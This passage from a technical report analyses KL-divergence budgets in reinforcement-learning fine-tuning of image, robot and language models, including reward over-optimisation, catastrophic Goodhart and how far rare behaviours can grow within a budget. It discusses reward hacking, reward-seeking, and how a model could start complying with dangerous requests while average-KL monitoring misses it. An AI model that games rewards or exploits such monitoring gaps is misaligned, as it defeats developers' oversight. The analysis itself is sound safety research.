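where $v_\theta$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$ are the velocities predicted by the policy and the base model. The same change in velocity produces 32 times as much KL at $a=0.1$ as at $a=0.7$. It also produces 81 times as much near the end of sampling, at $t=0.1$, as near the start, at $t=0.9$. A budget in nats therefore means little without the noise schedule.

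Liu and colleagues chose the noise level $a$ for its effect on exploration and image quality. At $a=0.1$, the model explored too little and learned slowly. Raising $a$ to about 0.7 sped up learning, but raising it further to 1.0 brought no additional gain. Much more noise ruined the images, and training failed.

### The first methods

The two 2023 papers use different budgets. Black and colleagues used PPO's clipping to limit changes from the sampling policy, but did not penalise distance from the base model. When they rewarded large file sizes, their model learned to add high-frequency noise and sharp edges, which are hard to compress. They left over-optimisation to future work.

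Fan and colleagues instead penalised the sum of each step's divergence from the base model. For efficiency, their gradient omits how changing the policy changes which noisy images it reaches. Tang and Munos found the same omission in language-model training. In a test on the single prompt "A green colored rabbit", training without the penalty could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes, while training with it gave high reward and aesthetic scores. With 183 varied prompts, the average reward rose from 0.13 to 0.58 and the aesthetic score barely changed, from 5.31 to 5.35.

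### What the penalty preserves

Flow-GRPO uses both clipping and a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues adjusted the penalty coefficient to keep the divergence from the base model small and nearly constant, which amounts to setting a total budget by hand. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three tasks: composing scenes with the right objects, rendering text, and scoring well under a model of human preferences. Before this training, the model scored 0.63, 0.59 and 21.72 on these tasks, respectively. The last three columns of the table show automatic ratings on a separate set of varied prompts.

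| Training | Task score | Aesthetic score | Image quality (DeQA) | Preference (ImageReward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Composition, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Composition, with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text, with penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| Human preference, no penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
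| Human preference, with penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

On the first two tasks, the penalty prevented most of the quality loss and barely reduced the reward, but it made training longer. On the third task, the ratings look fine without a penalty, probably because they measure much the same thing as the reward. But the images collapsed into a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. Ratings of individual images don't measure this loss of variety. The penalty kept the images varied, though some reward hacking remained on certain prompts.

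A penalty may not be the only remedy. *Dynamic-TreeRPO* (2025) reports promising results against over-optimisation without a KL term.

### Why clipping works poorly on image models

If an update shifts a step's mean enough to give a KL of $K$ nats, the log probability ratio for a sampled step is Gaussian, with mean $-K$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2K}$. At $K=0.02$, about 31% of the ratios fall outside the usual clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.2, although the policy has moved equally far in every case. The noise drawn during sampling therefore largely determines which samples lose their gradients.

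Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that the ratios in Flow-GRPO training averaged below 1, so samples with positive advantages rarely reached the upper clipping limit and clipping did little to restrain them. The reward kept rising while image quality and faithfulness to the prompt deteriorated.

They attribute the low ratios to the negative mean of the log ratio. That mean is only a tenth of a standard deviation below zero at $K=0.02$ but a full standard deviation below at $K=2$, so this bias should matter mainly after large changes to the policy. It can't fully explain the low ratios, because the exact ratio always averages 1 under the sampling policy. If a batch averages less than 1, either it missed some rare, very large ratios or the program computed something other than the exact ratio.

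Clipping also triggered often in the low-noise steps near the end and rarely in the high-noise ones, which would be expected if the same change in velocity produces far more KL near the end. Wang and colleagues correct the log ratio by adding $K$ back and multiplying by the step's noise, and they also rebalance the gradients across steps. The corrected ratio measures how far the mean has moved, not the KL. With these changes, image quality stayed stable at a similar reward.

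*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that when every update uses fresh samples from the current policy, only the penalty towards the base model has any effect.

### Using the exact divergence

*Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapts the mask that Qi and colleagues designed for language models. The original mask tests an approximate divergence, but *Flow-DPPO* can test the exact step KL, which has a simple formula and takes almost no extra computation.

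The theory is also less restrictive for images. Qi and colleagues' bound can guarantee an improvement for a 500-token response only if no token's total variation exceeds about 0.002. For ten denoising steps, the limit is 0.11, which corresponds to about 0.04 nats per step. The limit has to hold for every possible noisy image, so testing sampled images still doesn't provide the guarantee.

The table compares methods on GenEval2, a benchmark of complex scenes, after training on several rewards at once. CPS is an alternative way of adding noise to the sampler. The KL figures are distances from the base model, in thousandths.

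| Method | Stable Diffusion 3.5: score | KL | FLUX.2 (9B): score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 39.9 | 3.81 | 46.8 | 0.79 |
| GRPO-Guard | 47.8 | 3.33 | 49.0 | 1.01 |
| Flow-DPPO | 48.1 | 2.49 | 57.7 | 0.49 |
| Clipping with CPS | 44.6 | 3.18 | 47.1 | 1.66 |
| Flow-DPPO with CPS | 51.6 | 2.52 | 55.2 | 0.70 |

Flow-DPPO earned higher scores while staying closer to the base model, although its mask limits only the distance from the sampling policy. On Stable Diffusion, its advantage over GRPO-Guard was almost entirely a lower KL from the base model. However, with a single reward and CPS sampling on FLUX.2, clipping ended closer to the base model, at 0.24 compared with 0.68 for Flow-DPPO.

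Quality on unrelated prompts rose at first under every method and then declined, but it declined less with Flow-DPPO. The mask also helped when Ping and colleagues used each batch twice. The clipped methods levelled off or got worse, while Flow-DPPO kept improving.

Like the original, the mask keeps samples that would pull the policy back, even if they exceed the threshold. Training collapsed when the mask removed every sample above the threshold. A threshold of $10^{-7}$ slowed early learning compared with $10^{-5}$, but training was more stable and ended slightly higher.

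### Holding a flow policy to a set budget

Flow models can also control robots by turning noise into an action, such as a movement of the joints. Dong and colleagues start from a base policy that imitates recorded behaviour, then improve it with a critic, a network that estimates the future reward of an action. The critic makes mistakes, and a policy that moves far from the recorded behaviour can exploit them. Their method, Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching (TRQAM), therefore limits the KL between the fine-tuned and base policies' paths to a total budget of $B$ nats.

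The method maximises the critic's estimate minus $\lambda$ times this KL. It carries the critic's gradient backwards from the final action to every step and uses the result as a training target for the velocity. The target change in velocity is proportional to $1/\lambda$. For a given gradient, doubling $\lambda$ halves the target change and cuts its KL to a quarter. After each update, the program measures the KL, smooths it over recent updates to get $\bar D$, and sets

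$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\bar D-B)\big\}.$$

With the paper's step size of $\eta=0.01$ and a budget of 0.5 nats, a smoothed KL of 0.7 nats raises $\lambda$ by 0.002. If the smoothed KL is below the budget, $\lambda$ falls. Measuring the KL adds little computation because training already computes the difference between the two velocities.

Experiments on simulated robot-arm tasks compared TRQAM with two alternatives. With a fixed $\lambda$, the training loss exploded on one task and the success rate fell from over 80% to almost zero. Adding the KL as a separate penalty, with a weight adjusted by the same rule, prevented the collapse, but the divergence still drifted well above the budget, whereas TRQAM kept it close to the budget.

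In ten other control tasks with a budget of 0.5 nats, the smoothed KL differed from the budget by 5% on average, and by less than 13% 95% of the time. Control was less accurate on the 16-dimensional Gaussian mixture, where the same budget produced a KL of 1.45 nats.

After training on recorded data, TRQAM succeeded 68% of the time across 50 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, with eight random seeds each. The best competing method reached 46%, and the fixed-$\lambda$ version 35%. The researchers had tuned the budget for each group of tasks, but a single budget of 0.5 nats gave 63%. Most of the difference came from one puzzle that needed a larger budget, where success fell from 99% to 62%.

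Another experiment changed the budget during training. A simulated four-legged robot learned to cross a giant maze, first from recorded data with a budget of 0.5 nats and then by acting in the maze. For the second stage, the researchers either kept the budget at 0.5 nats or raised it to 3 or 4. The measured KL moved to each new target almost immediately. With 0.5 nats the robot improved slowly, with 3 it quickly reached about 98% success, and with 4 the results varied widely between runs. The researchers had used this task, among others, to choose the budget of 3 nats, so the experiment is better evidence that the method can follow a changing budget than that 3 is the right value.

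If the curvature is constant, a policy that goes from 0.5 to 3 nats away from the base model must move at least $(\sqrt3-\sqrt{0.5})^2\approx1.05$ nats from where it was before the switch. TRQAM has no separate step budget to slow that move.

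## What does a KL budget guarantee about the model's behaviour?

A total budget applies to a policy's whole distribution of outputs, but developers often care more about how often one behaviour occurs, such as giving dangerous instructions or cheating on a test. Let $p$ be the share of the base model's responses that show the behaviour, $q$ the share after fine-tuning, and $K$ the budget in nats per response.

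### From a budget to a rate

Sort all possible responses into those that show the behaviour and those that don't. Merging outcomes can't increase a KL divergence, so any policy within the budget satisfies

$$q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le K.$$

The largest $q$ that satisfies this is the highest rate the budget permits. A policy reaches it by rescaling the probabilities of the two groups of responses, as in the earlier calculation for pass rates.

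Finding that $q$ takes a numerical search. Pinsker's inequality is looser but simpler:

$$|q-p|\le\sqrt{K/2}.$$

One proof uses an inequality that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) applies to rewards. For any function $f$ of the response, the average of $f$ under the new policy is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the base model. Let $B$ be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, so that its average is $p$ under the base model and $q$ under the new policy, and take $f=t(B-p)$ for some positive $t$. Because $B$ lies between 0 and 1, the logarithm is at most $t^2/8$. Dividing by $t$ gives $q-p\le K/t+t/8$, and the right-hand side has its minimum, $\sqrt{K/2}$, at $t=\sqrt{8K}$. Replacing $B$ with $1-B$ gives the same limit on $p-q$.

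With a budget of 0.1 nats, no behaviour's rate can change by more than 22 percentage points. This is close to the exact limit for a behaviour with a base rate of 50%, but too loose to be of much use for a rare one, so the table gives exact limits for both directions of the KL divergence. The second column gives the quadratic approximation, calculated by treating the behaviour as a reward of 0 or 1 and using the formula for the predicted gain of one step.

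| Base rate | Quadratic formula | Highest rate, KL(new ‖ base) = 0.1 | Highest rate, KL(base ‖ new) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.4% | 72.0% | 71.3% |
| 1% | 5.4% | 8.1% | 12.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 2.26% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.045% | 1.2% | 9.5% |

A behaviour that the base model shows once in 10,000 responses can become 226 times as common within this budget, and the quadratic formula underestimates the new rate by a factor of five. When $q$ is small but much larger than $p$, the divergence in the usual order, with the new policy first, is about

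$$q\Big(\log\frac qp-1\Big).$$

The KL divergence needed to raise a behaviour to a given frequency grows only with the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity. Raising a behaviour to 1% of responses takes 0.036 nats if the base rate is one in 10,000 and 0.15 nats if it is one in a billion.

Larger budgets barely restrict rare behaviours. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token response, enough to raise a behaviour's probability from 0.01% to 62%. Making the behaviour certain takes $\log(1/p)$ nats, where $p$ is its initial probability, or 9.2 nats in this case.

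In the reverse order, the divergence needed to introduce a new behaviour barely depends on how rare it was. With a budget of 0.1 nats, even a behaviour that the base model never shows can reach 9.5%, whereas the usual order would make the divergence infinite. Removing a behaviour with a base rate of 1% produces an infinite divergence in the reverse order, but only 0.01 nats in the usual order.

### What an average can hide

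Developers normally average the divergence over prompts, so a policy can stay within a small budget and still change greatly on rare prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for dangerous instructions and the base model refuses 99% of these requests. If fine-tuning makes the model always comply with them but leaves its other answers unchanged, the divergence is 4.6 nats on the dangerous prompts but only 0.0046 nats on average, which is less than a twentieth of a 0.1-nat budget.

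The inequality for $q$ still holds here, because it concerns the share of all conversations in which the model complies with a dangerous request. That share rises from 0.001% to 0.1%. If the prompts used to measure the divergence include no dangerous requests, the measurement leaves out any change in how the model answers them, whether the limit is on the mean or the maximum.

A limit on each response also allows a much larger change over a whole deployment. A behaviour that occurs at a rate of 2.26% has a 90% chance of appearing at least once in 100 independent responses. At the original rate of one in 10,000, the chance is 1%.

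### Reward rises with the square root of the distance

The same inequality gives the earlier limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on the gain in a normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. Pinsker's limit is the same expression with $\sigma=\tfrac12$, the largest standard deviation a yes-or-no behaviour can have.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that reward rose during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, as the predicted gain of a single step does. But this reward was the score that training was maximising, so the relation doesn't show that the responses improved at the same rate.

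In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of people, because estimating people's true preferences precisely would have taken too many human labels. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train other reward models, called proxies. The researchers then optimised responses against a proxy and scored them with the gold model. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Under both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the distance from the initial policy grew.

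With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, their formula for the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from. The gain peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. If a run stops at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence, the formula gives 85% of the best gain. At four times the peak's divergence it gives 61%, and at 7.4 times nothing is left. Stopping somewhat early therefore loses little, but no fixed number of nats marks the peak, because it depends on the proxy.

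The formula can't be right very close to the initial policy, because its slope in $d$ becomes infinite there, while the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ allows a slope of at most $\sigma\sqrt2$.

Over-optimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found it in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. They measured true quality by win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge. The formula above fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, although a quadratic curve in its square root did about as well. Policies trained under tighter KL budgets also relied more on simple features such as length when they generalised beyond their data. Correcting the objective for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it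 worse.

### How preference data limits the useful budget

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how their constants depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one for the best achievable gain. In their model, every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, a dataset compares $M$ pairs, and a fraction $p_A$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. The gain then satisfies

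$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2p_AM)\}}.$$

The number of comparisons sets a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data provide no information about any others. At best, a policy can pick the best relevant response among those, and the largest of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. A budget much larger than $\log(p_AM)$ therefore can't increase true reward further, and it leaves room for over-optimisation.

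Extra data raises this limit slowly. If every response were relevant to every prompt, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit by 37%.

The experiments covered that range. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true, or "gold", rewards, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters served as proxies. For each proxy, the researchers found the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these highest scores, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$.

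A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results for the smallest proxy don't distinguish the predicted curve from that alternative. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better when the labels contained no noise. The researchers got similar results by reweighting sampled responses to approximate the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, but they didn't train any policies, so the rule remains untested on policy training runs, where a budget matters most.

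The theory also explains a plateau in true reward but not the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, so a policy's expected true reward equals its expected proxy reward. A decline requires a proxy that systematically overrates some responses.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

A small budget may not help if the proxy overrates a few responses by enormous amounts. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the measured reward as the true value plus an error. The measured reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding a value $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. They prove that if it is heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any chosen average measured reward while keeping its KL divergence from the base model below any positive limit, however small.

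The proof works by making extremely high rewards a little more common. Suppose the base model's measured reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for $t$ of at least 1. Rewards above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion responses. Raising their rate to one in 1,000 requires a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of how rare they were. The average reward among those responses is 15,000, so the mean measured reward rises by about 15. With a threshold of a million and a new rate of one in 100,000, the mean rises by the same amount with a divergence of 0.0003 nats.

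The trick fails when rewards have lighter tails. If the chance that a reward exceeds $t$ is $e^{-t}$, making rewards above 10,000 occur once in 1,000 responses takes about 10 nats of KL and raises the mean reward by about 10. Raising the threshold doesn't reduce the KL needed for the same gain.

If true value is light-tailed, its mean can hardly change at such small divergences. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the mean can rise by at most 0.2 at 0.02 nats and by 0.024 at 0.0003 nats. The policy thus has a huge measured reward but almost no real improvement. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

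A KL penalty doesn't prevent this either. The optimum $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}/Z$ exists only if $Z$, the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the base model's outputs, is finite. For a heavy-tailed reward, $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$.

The same problem can arise without a KL budget. Kwa and colleagues also consider selecting only responses whose measured reward exceeds a threshold. If the error in the measured reward is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected responses falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises, because a very high measured reward most likely comes from an extreme error.

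### How much do the premises hold?

The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training would find them. In the example, training would have to find responses that the base model produces once in a trillion attempts, and the policy gradient learns only from sampled responses. Training could still reach them through a series of less extreme responses, each more common than the next. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a penalty would more likely raise both the reward and the divergence, which might allow true value to rise as well.

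If the reward is bounded, a small KL divergence can raise the average reward only by a limited amount. For example, when a checker gives only 0 or 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the average score by at most 0.1. An exploit can still become more common, but it can't raise the average score by more than this. Clipping an unbounded reward also limits the gain, though it can introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system that would no longer distinguish large losses from ruinous ones.

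They also examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked approximately normal, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. These samples were too small to reveal one-in-a-trillion outcomes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have used 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

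This is limited evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and the tests measured the tail of the reward, which usually but not always reveals the tail of the error. Aouad and colleagues' results are also consistent with light tails. The best of $N$ draws from a distribution with a power-law tail grows like a power of $N$, but powers of $M$ fitted their data badly. However, they measured the gold model's scores for selected responses, so their results provide little evidence about extreme errors in the proxies.

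Light-tailed error alone doesn't make a proxy safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. The result depends mainly on independence. The optimal policy multiplies each probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, which splits into a factor for the error and a factor for the true value. When the two are independent, the policy therefore shifts towards high true value just as it would without any error.

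The guarantee fails without independence. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except when the true value lies between −1 and 1, where it has a large random error. Nearly all the very high scores come from this middle region, so selecting for them can't raise the average true value above about 1. The paper gives this limit as 0, but it is 1 because selection favours the top of the region. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models appear to have light tails. Another explanation they offer is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

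### Which behaviours become more common?

A budget limits how much any behaviour can change, but it doesn't determine which ones do. That depends on the reward. Take a policy with a separate logit for every response, and let a natural gradient step add $a$ times each response's advantage to its logit. To first order, the rate $p$ of a trait changes by

$$a\,p(1-p)\,\big(\bar R_{\text{with}}-\bar R_{\text{without}}\big),$$

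where the two averages are the mean rewards of responses with and without the trait. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher reward. It spreads as long as it tends to appear in responses that score well.

Suppose half of all responses pass a check, and one response in 10,000 has a trait that appears only in passing responses. With a step budget of 0.01 nats per response, $a$ is 0.28 and the trait's rate rises from 0.0100% to 0.0114%, though the budget would have allowed a rise to 0.38%. If responses with the trait score no higher than other passing responses, the trait's rate can at most double as the pass rate approaches 100%. The trait can become common only if responses with it keep scoring higher than the alternatives.

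Real networks share parameters between responses, so a trait can also spread when an update that reinforces another trait strengthens it too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. Until now, debate about how misaligned traits arise has relied mostly on qualitative arguments. In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures, which they tested on several training pipelines.

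Measuring how training pressures affect specific traits complements a KL budget, because two updates with the same divergence can have opposite effects on a trait such as deception. A developer who knows which pressure makes a trait more common can change that part of training, whereas tightening the budget slows both useful and harmful changes.

Slowing a trait's growth may not be enough to contain it if the pressure towards it persists. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to get a high reward instead of only about the task. In the toy model, reward-seeking can dominate after training however rare it was at the start, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the tasks must be, and the boundary for dominance is close to a straight line when both quantities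 are plotted on logarithmic scales. The toy model doesn't show how much diversity a real system would need.

### Setting a budget from a safety limit

The exact inequality also gives the largest budget that keeps a behaviour below a maximum acceptable rate. To guarantee that a behaviour with a base rate of one in 10,000 stays below one in 1,000, the total budget must be at most 0.0014 nats per response. For a 500-token response, that is 0.0000028 nats per token. LoGRA's small constant budget of 0.00015 nats per token would allow more than fifty times this limit in one update.

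A KL budget strict enough to guarantee that rare behaviours stay rare would prevent most useful training, so developers have to test for those behaviours directly. If 3,000 independent responses contain no example of a behaviour, its rate on the tested prompts is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, however far the model has diverged from the base model.

A KL budget applies to every behaviour at once, including those that nobody thought to test for. With a budget of 0.01 nats per response, no behaviour's overall rate can change by more than about 7 percentage points. A small budget can therefore rule out a sudden, widespread change in what the model does. It does not protect against harmful behaviour that was already common in the base model, because keeping that behaviour unchanged uses none of the budget.
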